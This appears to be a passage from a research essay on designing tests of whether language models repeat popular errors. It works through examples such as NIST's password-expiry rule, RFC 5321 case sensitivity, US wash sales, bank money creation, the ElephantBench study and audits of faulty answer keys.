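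The published text of an Internet standard stays fixed, and its errata are kept separately. One online copy of the email standard, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), has three verified corrections merged into the text, but it also has a notice at the top that this copy may not be used as a reference. An answer key should therefore cite the original text and any relevant erratum.

### Routine password changes

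The current NIST rule is that "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically." A verifier is the system that checks passwords, and a credential service provider (CSP) manages the accounts. The next sentence requires verifiers to force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

One paragraph of NIST SP 800-63B-4 can supply both a contradiction item and a control item. The contradiction item could be "Under NIST SP 800-63B-4, may an online service make its users change their passwords every 90 days?" The authoritative answer is no. The control item would be whether the service must force a change after evidence of a compromise, and the answer is yes in both the guideline and popular advice.

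The question must name the guideline because many organisations don't have to follow it. NIST wrote it for US government systems, and others can adopt it voluntarily. A private company that hasn't adopted it can make staff change their passwords without breaking any NIST rule. "Should companies require regular password changes?" is therefore a question about good practice, which the guideline can help answer but can't settle on its own.

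Popular pages disagree about whether people should change their passwords often. Peterson's *How Often Should I Change my Password?*, updated in May 2024, reports that most experts recommend a change at least every three months. SlashGear's *How Often Should You Change Your Passwords?* calls the benefit of frequent changes a myth. The counter on Peterson's page showed 120,744 views, but views don't measure how many documents in a training collection make the same claim.

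The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, also gave the popular advice to change passwords often, according to IBTimes UK's *Carnegie Mellon university professor reveals why enforced password changes are a security risk*. When a Carnegie Mellon professor asked why, the agency's social media staff replied that it must be good advice because the agency changed its own passwords every 60 days.

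The practice can also outlast official support for it. Germany's federal security agency dropped password expiry from its recommendations in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed German companies three times over the next three years, and 45% of participants said their companies still used password expiry. They recruited participants through the agency's own newsletter, whose readers probably follow its advice more closely than most, so the true figure may be higher. This is evidence of what companies do, not of the support share (q).

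### How NIST's own guidance changed

The advice has official roots, as the successive texts from NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, show:

| Year | Document | Position on periodic changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Federal standard on password usage | Required at least once a year |
| 2006 | Login guideline, version 1.0.2, Appendix A | No rule, but examples with changes every two and ten years |
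| 2009 | Draft guide to password management | Each organisation should decide |
| 2017 | SP 800-63B | SHOULD NOT require them |
| 2025 | SP 800-63B-4 | SHALL NOT require them |

The National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985) limited a password's lifetime to one year and called for the shortest practical lifetime within that limit. The reason given was that a password might have been stolen without anyone noticing, and replacing it with an unrelated one would end the risk from the old one. The popular advice to change passwords every three months therefore partly repeats an outdated standard, although three months is much stricter than the one-year limit.

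News reports often trace the advice to the 2004 guideline instead. Fortune (2017) reported that Appendix A, written by NIST's Bill Burr, included a recommendation to change passwords every 90 days. Sophos News (2017) called the appendix "oft-mangled" but summarised it as advising regular changes. The 2006 version of the appendix contains no such recommendation, and the errata show no substantive changes to the appendix since the first version.

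Password changes do appear in the appendix's arithmetic. At one security level, NIST wanted an attacker to have no more than a 1 in 16,384 (2¹⁴) chance of guessing a particular user's password during its lifetime. It estimated that an eight-character password chosen under strict rules would have a strength of 30 bits, which corresponds to about 2³⁰ guesses. The attacker could therefore have

2³⁰ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁶ ≈ 65,000 attempts

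One example is a system that locks an account for 24 hours after six failed attempts and requires a new password every two years. An attacker would get at most 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 attempts in that time, far below the limit. At that rate, the password could stay in use for almost 30 years before reaching that limit.

Anyone who relied on Fortune's account to write an answer key would get the history of the popular error wrong. The mistake might itself make a good test item, because the claim about 90 days appears in articles that correct the original advice, and probably few pages correct the claim. Confirming that would require a count of such pages.

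By 2009, NIST doubted the value of password expiry. Its *Guide to Enterprise Password Management (Draft)* accepts that expiry limits the damage from some stolen passwords, but notes that an attacker who records a user's typing can also capture the new password. Cutting the expiry period from 60 to 30 days does little to stop attackers from cracking stored passwords, because they can compensate by doubling their hardware. Users also tend to change their passwords only slightly, for example from "password07" to "password08".

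Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended password expiry. He suggested adding the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire." The final version of the rule does not include that sentence.

Testers should record two wrong answers to this item separately, because they probably have different causes. An answer that NIST requires regular password changes repeats the popular error, while an answer that NIST discourages but permits them gives the 2017 rule. Test authors can also easily miss the change from SHOULD NOT to SHALL NOT, because NIST's *Change Log* for the guideline omits it, though it lists a longer minimum password length in the same section.

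### Capital letters in email addresses

The email standard is also known as RFC 5321, part of the Requests for Comments (RFC) series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. In an address such as Smith@example.com, the part before the at sign is called the local part and the part after it is the domain. Section 2.4 of Klensin reads, "The local-part of a mailbox MUST BE treated as case sensitive." Smith and smith may therefore be different people on some systems. The domain is not case sensitive. The same section discourages making use of case differences in the local part, because doing so makes it harder for mail systems to work together.

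In practice, capital letters in the local part of an email address rarely matter. The large email services don't necessarily break the standard by ignoring them. Under section 2.3.11, only the host named in the domain may interpret the local part. A server that passes a message along must leave the capitals as they are, but on this reading the receiving host can deliver mail for Smith and smith to the same mailbox.

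Popular pages can describe this situation correctly and still give opposite answers. Mailmeteor's *Are email addresses case sensitive?* opens with "No" and then quotes section 2.4. A blog post with the same title, *Are Email Addresses Case Sensitive?*, answers that the local part could be case sensitive, but adds that no widely used mail system distinguishes addresses by case. A researcher who classified pages by their first word would conclude that these two disagree, although they make almost the same factual claims.

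Technical documentation can also be unclear. django-allauth's *Email*, a guide for programmers who use a popular login package, states that RFC 5321 weakened the rule on capitals in email addresses to "MAY be case-sensitive". The standard uses that phrase in a comment on the format of addresses, but section 2.4 still says MUST. The two passages are compatible if the receiving host may choose to distinguish capitals and every other server must allow for that choice. A model that has learned only the comment could easily conclude that relaying servers may ignore capitals.

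A question about email addresses therefore has to specify whether it is about the standard or about practice:

| Question | Answer | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Are email addresses case sensitive? | Depends on what the person means | None, because both answers are defensible |
| Under RFC 5321, may a relaying server change Smith@example.com to smith@example.com? | No | Contradiction, if most pages imply that it may |
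| Under RFC 5321, is the domain case sensitive? | No | Control item |
| Do widely used email services usually treat Smith and smith as the same local part? | Yes | Check on knowledge of common practice |

The last question is useful because a model that states the rule correctly but expects ordinary email to be misdelivered because of a capital letter has also misunderstood something. For most users, the answer about practice is more helpful, and a model that gives it in reply to the first question has not repeated a falsehood.

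The rule does matter to some people. In *Respecting RFC 5321*, a discussion on the forum of the app store F-Droid, someone who had run a private mail server for about 20 years complained that software projects ignore it. In *A/S outstanding issue #51 (email addresses in HTML forms)*, from October 2022, a participant in an IETF working group proposed restating the rule in new guidance on web forms.

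That guidance is part of a wider revision of the email standards. Klensin's draft *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2024) would replace RFC 5321 if approved. A companion document, Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (2026), was in the queue for publication in November 2026. An item about what "the email standard" requires could therefore soon refer to a different document, even if the rule stays the same. Citing RFC 5321 by number avoids this problem.

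### Standards behind a paywall

The NIST and IETF texts are free online, so a model's training data probably includes them. Many other standards are for sale, including most of those from the International Organization for Standardization. For these, the training data may contain manuals, course notes and blog posts that describe the standard, but not the standard itself.

Keeping a standard out of the training text with a paywall barely changes the support share, because the standard is only one document. Suppose 40 free pages take a side on what a standard requires and 10 are right, so q is 10/40, or 25%. Adding the standard to the training text would raise q only to 11/41, or 27%. The paywall probably has a greater effect on the number of pages that quote the standard, because fewer will exist if few people can read or reproduce it. Those pages may help a model answer questions that cite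 the standard.

A wrong answer about a paywalled standard is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the correct rule and given the popular answer anyway, or it may never have encountered the rule. Giving the model the relevant clause can help separate these explanations. The model may have seen the text despite the paywall, since free drafts, unauthorised copies and long quotations may be online.

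For each item, a test author could record whether the standard is free and whether free pages quote the relevant clause. Free standards are the better starting point, partly because sceptics can check the answer key without buying anything.

### Selling shares at a loss

US investors can often deduct losses on shares from their taxable income, which gives them an incentive to sell shares that have fallen in price, claim the loss and buy the same shares back. Section 1091 of the tax code, in govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, limits this by disallowing the loss on a "wash sale", in which the investor acquires "substantially identical" shares within 30 days before or after the sale. Including the day of the sale, the period is 61 days.

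Someone who has heard only of a "30-day rule" might think that the period starts with the sale. Here is an example in which that mistake would matter. An investor has owned 100 shares for a year, buys another 100 on 10 June and sells the original 100 on 20 June:

| Step | Per share | For 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Original purchase | $50 | $5,000 |
| Purchase of replacement shares, 10 June | $32 | $3,200 |
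| Sale of the original shares, 20 June | $30 | $3,000 |
| Loss that the investor cannot deduct now | $20 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the replacement shares for tax purposes | $52 | $5,200 |

The investor bought nothing after the sale, but the purchase ten days before it still makes this a wash sale. This only postpones the deduction for the loss. Under subsection (d), the tax cost of a replacement share is the cost of the original share plus the replacement's price minus the sale price, which here is 50 + (32 − 30) = $52. If the investor later sells the replacement shares at $60 each, the taxable gain is $8 a share instead of $28.

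A test item could ask whether this investor can deduct the loss in June under section 1091. The authoritative answer is no. The question should specify that the investor is not a dealer in securities, because the section exempts losses that dealers incur in the ordinary course of business.

It is much less certain that the popular answer is yes. FileTax, a tax information site, gives the 61-day period correctly and explains that the loss is deferred. CertFuel's *Wash Sales*, an exam guide, warns that the period is "61 days, not 30". The warning suggests students often make this mistake, but the page itself supports the authoritative answer. PolicyRisk's *Internal Revenue Code* uses the phrase "30-day rule" in its summary and also gives the full text of the statute.

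Three pages are too few to establish q, but they give some reason to suspect that it is high. If it is, the item may be a control, like the one about the Indian tenant whose landlord changes the locks. People can hold a false belief that few web pages state, perhaps because they remember a rule's nickname better than its details. A model trained on those pages might have less trouble with the rule than its users do.

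### When official guidance simplifies the law

FileTax also states that purchases in a spouse's account count, and that a wash sale involving a retirement account can make the loss permanent. The statute refers only to purchases by "the taxpayer" and does not mention retirement accounts. FileTax may still be right, since regulations, rulings and court decisions can fill in what a statute leaves out, but an answer key for these points would need to cite one of those sources.

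Government guides to tax law can create a similar problem. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for official explanations that make complicated law seem simple without changing it. A tax agency's plain-language guide might present a disputed point as settled, add the agency's own interpretation or leave out an exception. The guide could help most readers and still be wrong about a particular case.

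The exception for dealers shows how this could happen. If an official guide told readers they can never deduct a loss after buying the same shares within 30 days of the sale, nearly all of them would get the right result, but a dealer might not. The guide would then contradict the statute on a question about a dealer.

In this kind of test, the guide counts as a popular secondary source even though a government wrote it. Other websites may copy it because it is official and easy to read, and a model could then learn the simplified rule from sources that all look reliable. A test author who used the guide as the answer key would reward the model for giving that simplified rule. When official texts conflict, the author needs a rule for which one prevails.

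### How banks create money

Many economics textbooks explain bank lending with the *money multiplier*. A bank receives a deposit of £100, keeps £10 as a reserve and lends out £90. The borrower spends the money, the seller deposits it in another bank, and that bank lends out £81. If this continues indefinitely, total deposits reach

100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100 / 0.1 = £1,000

In this account, the central bank controls the total by controlling the quantity of reserves, the balances that commercial banks hold with it.

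McLeay, Radia and Thomas (2014) reject this description in a Bank of England article, *Money creation in the modern economy*. When a bank grants a mortgage, it credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, which is new money. The bank doesn't need a saver's deposit to lend out. If higher deposits lead banks to want more reserves, the Bank of England normally supplies them on demand.

| | Textbook multiplier | Bank of England article |
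|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Deposits and reserves | The loan |
| What the central bank normally sets | The quantity of reserves | The interest rate on reserves |
| What limits lending | The quantity of reserves | Profitability, risk, regulation, customers' behaviour and, ultimately, interest rates |

The article also contradicts the opposite error, that banks can create as much money as they like. A bank has to lend profitably, and it may lose the new deposit to a competitor when the borrower spends it. Repaying loans also destroys money. A model that has learned to reject the multiplier could easily overcorrect, so testers should check for both mistakes.

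This answer key has less authority than a statute. McLeay and colleagues describe how a banking system works, and other economists can disagree with them. They call it a misconception that banks act simply as intermediaries, but banks do borrow from some people and lend to others, so the idea is not entirely wrong. Their account also depends on place and time. Britain had no reserve requirements when they wrote, and they note that in exceptional circumstances the central bank can increase the amount of money directly by buying assets.

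A fair question would be "According to the Bank of England's 2014 article, does the central bank normally determine the amount of lending by fixing the quantity of reserves?" The authoritative answer is no. A good control question would be "Can the central bank influence the amount of money in the economy?", because the answer is yes in both the article and the popular account.

The popular answer here has respectable sources. Credit Writedowns' *How Money Matters* (2014) contrasts the Bank's article with an older publication's account, in which banks lend from their excess reserves and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, controls the total. McLeay and colleagues themselves accept that the multiplier can be useful for introducing the subject in textbooks.

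Money creation is a useful comparison with password changes because the mistaken account of it appears in textbooks, while the password myth appears mainly on casual pages. If models favour a textbook style as they favoured a newspaper style in the experiments described earlier, they should do worse on money creation than on the password myth at a similar support share.

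## How can disagreements be found at scale?

Software can find thousands of pairs of web pages that appear to contradict each other, but few pairs contain a popular error and an authoritative text that contradicts it. Many of the pages differ only because they refer to different dates or places, or use different definitions. ElephantBench, a test from August 2026, shows how to search a large collection of pages efficiently and how models' knowledge of conflicting answers grows with model size. It does not mark either answer as correct, so a test of popular errors could not use it unchanged.

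### From a statute to a test question

German tenants can object to a landlord's notice of termination on grounds of hardship. Until the end of 2024, the objection needed a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has required only "text form", which includes email. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote a test question about this change, which also makes a good example of the general procedure:

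| Step | What the researcher does | Tenancy example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a register | Picks a dated collection of authoritative texts | German federal statutes in their successive versions |
| 2. Extract a claim | Reduces a provision to one statement that someone could check on its own | Since 1 January 2025, a German tenant can make this objection by email |
| 3. Retrieve popular pages | Searches for pages on the same point and saves the full text | Advice pages about objecting to a termination |
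| 4. Classify each pair | Marks the page as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated | A page that insists on a signature conflicts; a page about rent increases is unrelated |
| 5. Write a neutral question | Asks about the point without hinting at either answer | "Was a German tenant's emailed objection to a termination in February 2025 formally valid?" |
| 6. Keep the evidence | Stores the passages, dates and links for both sides | Section 574b with its start date, and each page with its publication date |

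Nobody has counted how many advice pages still say a signature is required, so this is only a candidate item until step 4 finds some.

Step 2 is difficult because a sentence can change meaning when taken out of its document. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft system that first drops sentences with nothing to check. It then drops sentences whose meaning remains unclear even in context, and splits the rest into separate claims.

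They also propose a test for missing context. A fact-checker looks for evidence on a short version of the claim and on a version with all the available context. If the verdicts differ, the short version left out something important. "Patients can take doxycycline with milk" would probably fail this test, because the advice for Doryx does not apply to Oracea.

In step 3, the researcher needs whole pages, not the short extracts that search engines display. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, found that extracts for the question "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles were about different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of the first car, so they did not contradict each other.

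Step 4 needs a strict definition of conflict. ElephantBench counts two pages as conflicting only if they describe the same attribute of the same subject and the values they give cannot both hold unconditionally. Leaving out a contraindication would not count as a conflict under this definition, so a study of drug labels should have a separate category for omissions. Pairs that agree are also worth keeping because they can supply control items.

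Step 6 can follow the example of Xiong and colleagues, who released their drug-label questions as a frozen snapshot with an identifier for each label, so that later versions can track revisions and withdrawals. Popular pages also need to be saved in a snapshot with identifiers, because their owners can edit or delete them at any time.

### Three places to start

A researcher who starts from the authoritative text has an answer key from the outset. The drawback is that many provisions may have no popular error attached to them. Cattan and colleagues' results suggest how rare such errors might be in ordinary search results. They collected 458 questions from datasets likely to produce conflicts, retrieved about nine web pages for each, and had trained annotators classify the disagreements:

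| Relationship between the pages | Questions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Different answers that can all be correct | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 |
| Some pages are outdated | 62 |
| Some pages are wrong | 5 |

Only five questions had the kind of conflict most useful for testing popular error. The researchers think this is partly because search engines rank misleading pages lower. The questions were also about general knowledge, and the mix reflects how the researchers chose them, so errors about specialist topics may be more common. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which reuses the dataset, had to plant false information to study this kind of conflict.

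Researchers who start from a popular page know that someone has published the claim, but they must then find a text that settles it. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) searched Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other. They split passages from important articles into 89,300 facts and used a language model to select 1,880 that might be contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia. Human annotators dropped about half of these because the extracted fact did not faithfully reflect its source paragraph. Of the 955 left, 331 were inconsistent with another part of Wikipedia.

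Half the candidates were lost, which suggests that faulty extraction creates many false conflicts, although garbled facts are also more likely than accurate ones to look contradictory and pass the filter. In a separate random sample of 700 facts, the system flagged 44, of which people confirmed 23. The best fully automatic detector scored an inconsistent fact higher than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person therefore still has to check each conflict.

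The third option is to start from records of changes, such as amendments, label revisions and errata. Prior and colleagues produced 312 questions this way, which experts then checked. A program picked a provision and paired it with its previous version. A language model confirmed that the change affected something substantive, such as a right, a deadline or an amount, and wrote a short case with a date that determined which version applied. The researchers took the old versions from a private website because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of them. An answer key built this way should therefore also cite the official gazette.

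Researchers can use change records to find outdated pages, especially about obscure subjects. CBS News reported that, in the 2014 study of how quickly Wikipedia reflected FDA safety warnings, editors updated 58% of the articles on the most common drugs within two weeks, but only 20% of those on less common drugs. However, this method is unlikely to find claims that were never true, such as the Free Parking jackpot.

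Each register also has gaps or quirks that affect what a search can find:

- The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, can show which sections changed recently and compare earlier versions, according to FDLP's *New eCFR Website*. Programs can retrieve its data through an interface that eCFR's *Developer Resources* describes.
- FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview* describes a searchable record of changes since January 2016. It leaves out changes to approved uses and dosage, and it excludes generic and nonprescription drugs, so a search there would not turn up the dispute about phenylephrine.
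- The RFC series of internet standards has errata that, according to RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs*, can be technical or editorial, and verified, unverified, rejected or held for a future revision. Only verified technical errata are a sound basis for an answer key.

The RFC index also shows whether a document replaces an older one or only updates part of it. A program that treated every update as a replacement would mark many current rules as obsolete.

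Incomplete records can mislead the models that check documents, too. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave four models answers that cited replaced RFCs and asked them to find the errors. The models could read the title, date and summary of both the old and the new document. For 24 of these answers, the researchers also supplied a record that wrongly listed the old document as in force:

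| Model | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

It would be safer to have the model compare the texts first and to look up the register separately. Shah and colleagues also asked about the same document as of a date before its replacement existed, when citing it was correct. An item about an amended rule could likewise ask about one date before the amendment and one after. A model that always gives the old rule, or always the new one, will get one of the two dates wrong.

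### Conflicts that are not really conflicts

Most candidates need screening for differences that have nothing to do with error. This table combines problems from these projects with examples from law and pharmacology:

| What differs | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Pages from different years give 35 and 38 countries with same-sex marriage | When the page appeared and when the rule took effect |
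| Jurisdiction | A minor's contract is voidable in the United States but void in India | The country each page is about |
| Dose or product | A maximum dose for adults and a lower one for children | The brand, form, dose and type of patient |
| Definition or scope | Two founding dates for a company, one of them for a division | Exactly what each page counts or describes |
| Precision | "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" | Whether one value is a rounded version of the other |
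| Identity | Two people with the same name | Enough detail to tell them apart |
| Who makes the claim | A page quotes a myth in order to correct it | Whether the page itself endorses the claim |

Even with official sources, differences in dates can make a correct page look wrong. A US regulation usually takes effect some time after it is published, and eCFR usually adds the change about two business days after it takes effect. A page written between publication and that update might correctly describe the new rule while eCFR still shows the old one.

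Semnani and colleagues found that all their automatic systems often confused people or things with the same name. Terms with both a legal and an everyday meaning cause a similar problem in specialist texts. To a layperson, an email is "in writing", but under German law it does not meet the requirement for written form.

### How ElephantBench finds conflicts

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested whether models remember more than one published account of an obscure fact. To build ElephantBench, they searched web pages that a standard quality filter had rejected, because they assumed developers give these pages little extra weight in training.

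The collection was treated as a graph in which each document is a point. A "support" line joins two documents that agree about a specific fact, and a "conflict" line joins two that disagree. Comparing every pair would take far too much computation, because n documents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Even 1,000 documents make 499,500 pairs.

To reduce the number of document pairs to compare, the researchers used a language model to give each document a subject label, then compared documents that shared a label. These pairs made up at most 6.6% of all possible pairs. The researchers then added pairs of documents that had different labels but mentioned the same person, organisation or event. In a second prompt, they asked the model to read both documents in full and mark the pair as support, conflict or neither.

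The researchers sampled 4,127 conflicts and collected the documents that supported each side. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote two questions about each conflict, one that named the subject and one that identified it through clues, for 8,254 in total. A model with web access looked for outside evidence for both answers, and people reviewed the questions that passed. Only 1,094 questions (13%) remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

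Those 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,094 separate conflicts would. About a quarter involve direct disagreements between reports. The largest group, 459 questions, involves differences of scope or definition, and anyone building a test of popular error would have to discard many of these.

### What 32 models remembered

The models answered from memory and were told to give every value they recalled if sources disagreed. A response was complete if it gave all the reference answers, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or included a wrong answer. Three people also graded responses from four of the models, and the automatic grader agreed with them on 90–93% of responses.

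The best model, Kimi-K3, gave complete answers to 52.4% of the questions and failed on only 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did almost as well, at about 50% complete. The results for the Qwen3.5 family show the effect of size most clearly:

| Parameters | Complete | Partial | Failed | Complete share of non-failed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.65% | 17.00% | 81.35% | 9% |
| 4 billion | 9.69% | 39.03% | 51.28% | 20% |
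| 9 billion | 12.25% | 46.25% | 41.50% | 21% |
| 27 billion | 19.47% | 55.48% | 25.05% | 26% |
| 35 billion | 21.02% | 55.94% | 23.03% | 27% |
| 122 billion | 28.24% | 57.22% | 14.53% | 33% |
| 397 billion | 32.27% | 59.23% | 8.50% | 35% |

From the smallest model to the largest, failures fell by 73 percentage points, while partial answers rose by 42 points and complete ones by 31. We would expect this pattern if models usually learn one account of a fact first and the other only at a larger size, as the U-shaped explanation of scaling suggests. But the published scores do not show whether partial answers gave the more common account or the rarer one. The grader assessed each reference answer separately, so someone with the graded responses could check.

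Model family and reasoning settings also affect how often models give complete answers. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model gave complete answers to 10.2% of questions, about half the rate of the same-sized model from the older Qwen3.5 family. Letting models reason before answering raised the rate by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. For example, the smallest gave both 1817 and 1818 as reported birth years for Frederick Douglass without reasoning, but only 1818 with it. A scaling test should therefore compare models from the same family with the same reasoning settings.

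### Whether more documents help

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public training collection supported each answer. For every question, they called the larger count the majority side and the smaller one the minority side. They then fitted the equation

Y = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ε

where Y is the share of models whose response to the question was, for example, complete. The quantities z₁ and z₂ are the logarithms of the majority and minority counts, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The constants α, β₁ and β₂ come from the fit, and ε is the part that the equation does not explain. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, when one count rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

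| Count that rises | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| Minority side | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

More models recall one account instead of none when more documents give the majority answer, and more recall both accounts when more documents give the minority answer. If specialist topics work the same way, the number of pages that repeat a drug label's wording could strongly affect whether models recall it, even when far more pages repeat the popular error.

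These associations don't establish causation. Fame could explain part of the pattern, because a well-known person may have more pages about both versions of their life and may also be easier for models to memorize. The collection is also only a stand-in for the training text of most of the models.

Two other limits of the equation matter more for a scaling study. It combines all 32 models, so it does not show whether larger models depend less on document counts. It also uses the counts themselves rather than the support share (q). A question with 10 pages on one side and 20 on the other has the same share as one with 1,000 and 2,000, but a small model may have learned nothing about the first.

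### What a test of popular errors would have to change

ElephantBench cannot measure whether a model gives the more common account or the correct one, because it treats both accounts as verified and names neither as correct. For a question about Mother Teresa's reported birth date, the reference answers are 26 and 27 August 1910. Models that gave both typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which she considered her true birthday. A model that gave only the 26th, the correct date, would have received only partial credit.

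ElephantBench's rule that both answers need reliable outside support would also remove many useful items. The rule makes sense for collecting two credible accounts, but in a test of popular error, the wrong answer only needs evidence that people repeat it. An error that appears only on blogs might be ideal, but ElephantBench would reject it.

Each authoritative text should be compared only with the popular pages that a search retrieves for it. With 5,000 provisions and 20 pages for each, there would be 100,000 pairs to classify, whereas comparing all 105,000 documents with each other would mean about 5.5 billion. The search should cover the whole web, because respected sources repeat errors too, as the hospital leaflet on doxycycline shows. Choosing rejected pages, as ElephantBench does, would miss many of these errors. News and public information make up 39% of ElephantBench's questions.

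The instructions and the scoring would also have to change. Asking a model to list every value it remembers tests its memory, but not which answer it would give an ordinary user. A better test would ask for one answer and record whether it is the authoritative one, the popular one, another error or a refusal. A separate run could then ask for all known answers, to show whether a model that gave the popular answer also knew the authoritative one.

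Some existing questions could be adapted. One is about how many New Zealand MPs voted for a marriage bill at its first reading, which different pages report as 78 and 80. No model gave both numbers. The parliamentary record can settle which is correct, so once an expert reviewer had confirmed the entry, a revised question could cite the record and accept only the number given there.

### Two other ways to get paired answers

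Researchers can also write the false answers instead of searching for them. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) started with highly rated answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum. A language model introduced an error into each, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA" in a sentence about copying cells. People then kept the altered answers that were plausible but false, which produced 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers. Because the errors are artificial, few people may believe or repeat them, but they could still serve as a comparison. If larger models became better at rejecting invented errors but no better at rejecting equally difficult popular ones, popularity would be a likely explanation.

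The HistoricalMisinfo dataset, from *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), pairs factual accounts of 500 events from 45 countries and regions with false, revisionist accounts that people have promoted. One event is the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, which Soviet officials either ignored or described as a small industrial accident. The researchers compiled the accounts without professional historians and do not treat them as definitive. They also did not count how often each account appears online.

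Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of responses to neutral prompts did not align with the factual account. Very few of these presented the revisionist account as true. Most softened or left out the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid, so checking only for the revisionist account would have missed nearly all of them.

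## Who decides which side is right?

Experts should decide, by reading the authoritative text without seeing any model's answer. An accurate answer key matters more in a test of popular error than in most tests, because a wrong key makes a correct model look as if it had copied a popular mistake. Audits have found many faulty keys in tests of expert knowledge, including tests of medicine and cybersecurity. Models can help find the items that need checking, but they share too many errors to replace the experts.

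### What a wrong key does to the results

Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the key is wrong on 50 of them, or 5%. A model gives the right answer to 90% of the questions, whether or not the key is right:

| Items | Answers marked right | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 950 with a correct key | 855 | 95 |
| 50 with a wrong key | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 860 | 140 |

Of the 140 answers marked wrong, 45, about a third, are correct answers to questions where the key is wrong. (The five answers marked right in the second row are cases where the model made the same mistake as the key.) In an ordinary test, the main harm would be a score of 86% instead of 90%. In a test of popular error, a wrong key often has the two answers swapped, so the model's right answer is labelled "popular". A researcher could then wrongly report 45 cases of the model copying a popular error.

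If the key is wrong on a fraction e of the items and the model is right on a fraction a, the share of apparent errors that come from the key is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

When e is 5%, this share rises from 7% for a model that is right 60% of the time to 32% at 90% accuracy and 72% at 98%, so apparent errors are less informative about more accurate models.

Wrong answer keys can also look like inverse scaling. On the 50 bad items, a small model that is right 60% of the time would score 40%, and a larger one that is right 90% of the time would score 10%. The larger model would still score higher on the whole test, by 86% to 59%. But a researcher who selected the items on which larger models do worse would pick up those with wrong keys along with any that reflect genuine popular errors.

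Searching for disagreements also makes wrong answer keys more common. Suppose a team compares 10,000 legal provisions with popular pages, and the pages are wrong about 200 of them. If the team misreads 1% of the other 9,800 provisions, 98 correct pages will appear to be wrong. The team will then have 298 candidate items, about a third of them with wrong keys.

### What audits have found

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models 3,076 medical questions. On 107 of them, no model gave the answer in the key. On 94 of those 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, so either the key was wrong or the models shared a mistake.

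The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the answer keys of 612 questions without seeing the other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, then re-examined every complaint. A complaint stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

| Questions | Checked | Complaints that stood | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another answer equally good | Question ambiguous |
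|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models got right (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the faulty questions had no single right answer, so correcting the key would not have fixed them. The audit upheld the key on 35 of the 94 questions where the models had agreed with each other, and shared mistakes are more likely among these. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the models' ranking. Bad keys may therefore have little effect on a ranking but make a list of individual errors unreliable, and a study of popular error needs that list. The whole audit relied on models, and no clinicians have confirmed its findings.

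The 5% in the earlier calculation is realistic. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten common machine-learning test sets, and that 6.49% of questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, contain errors.

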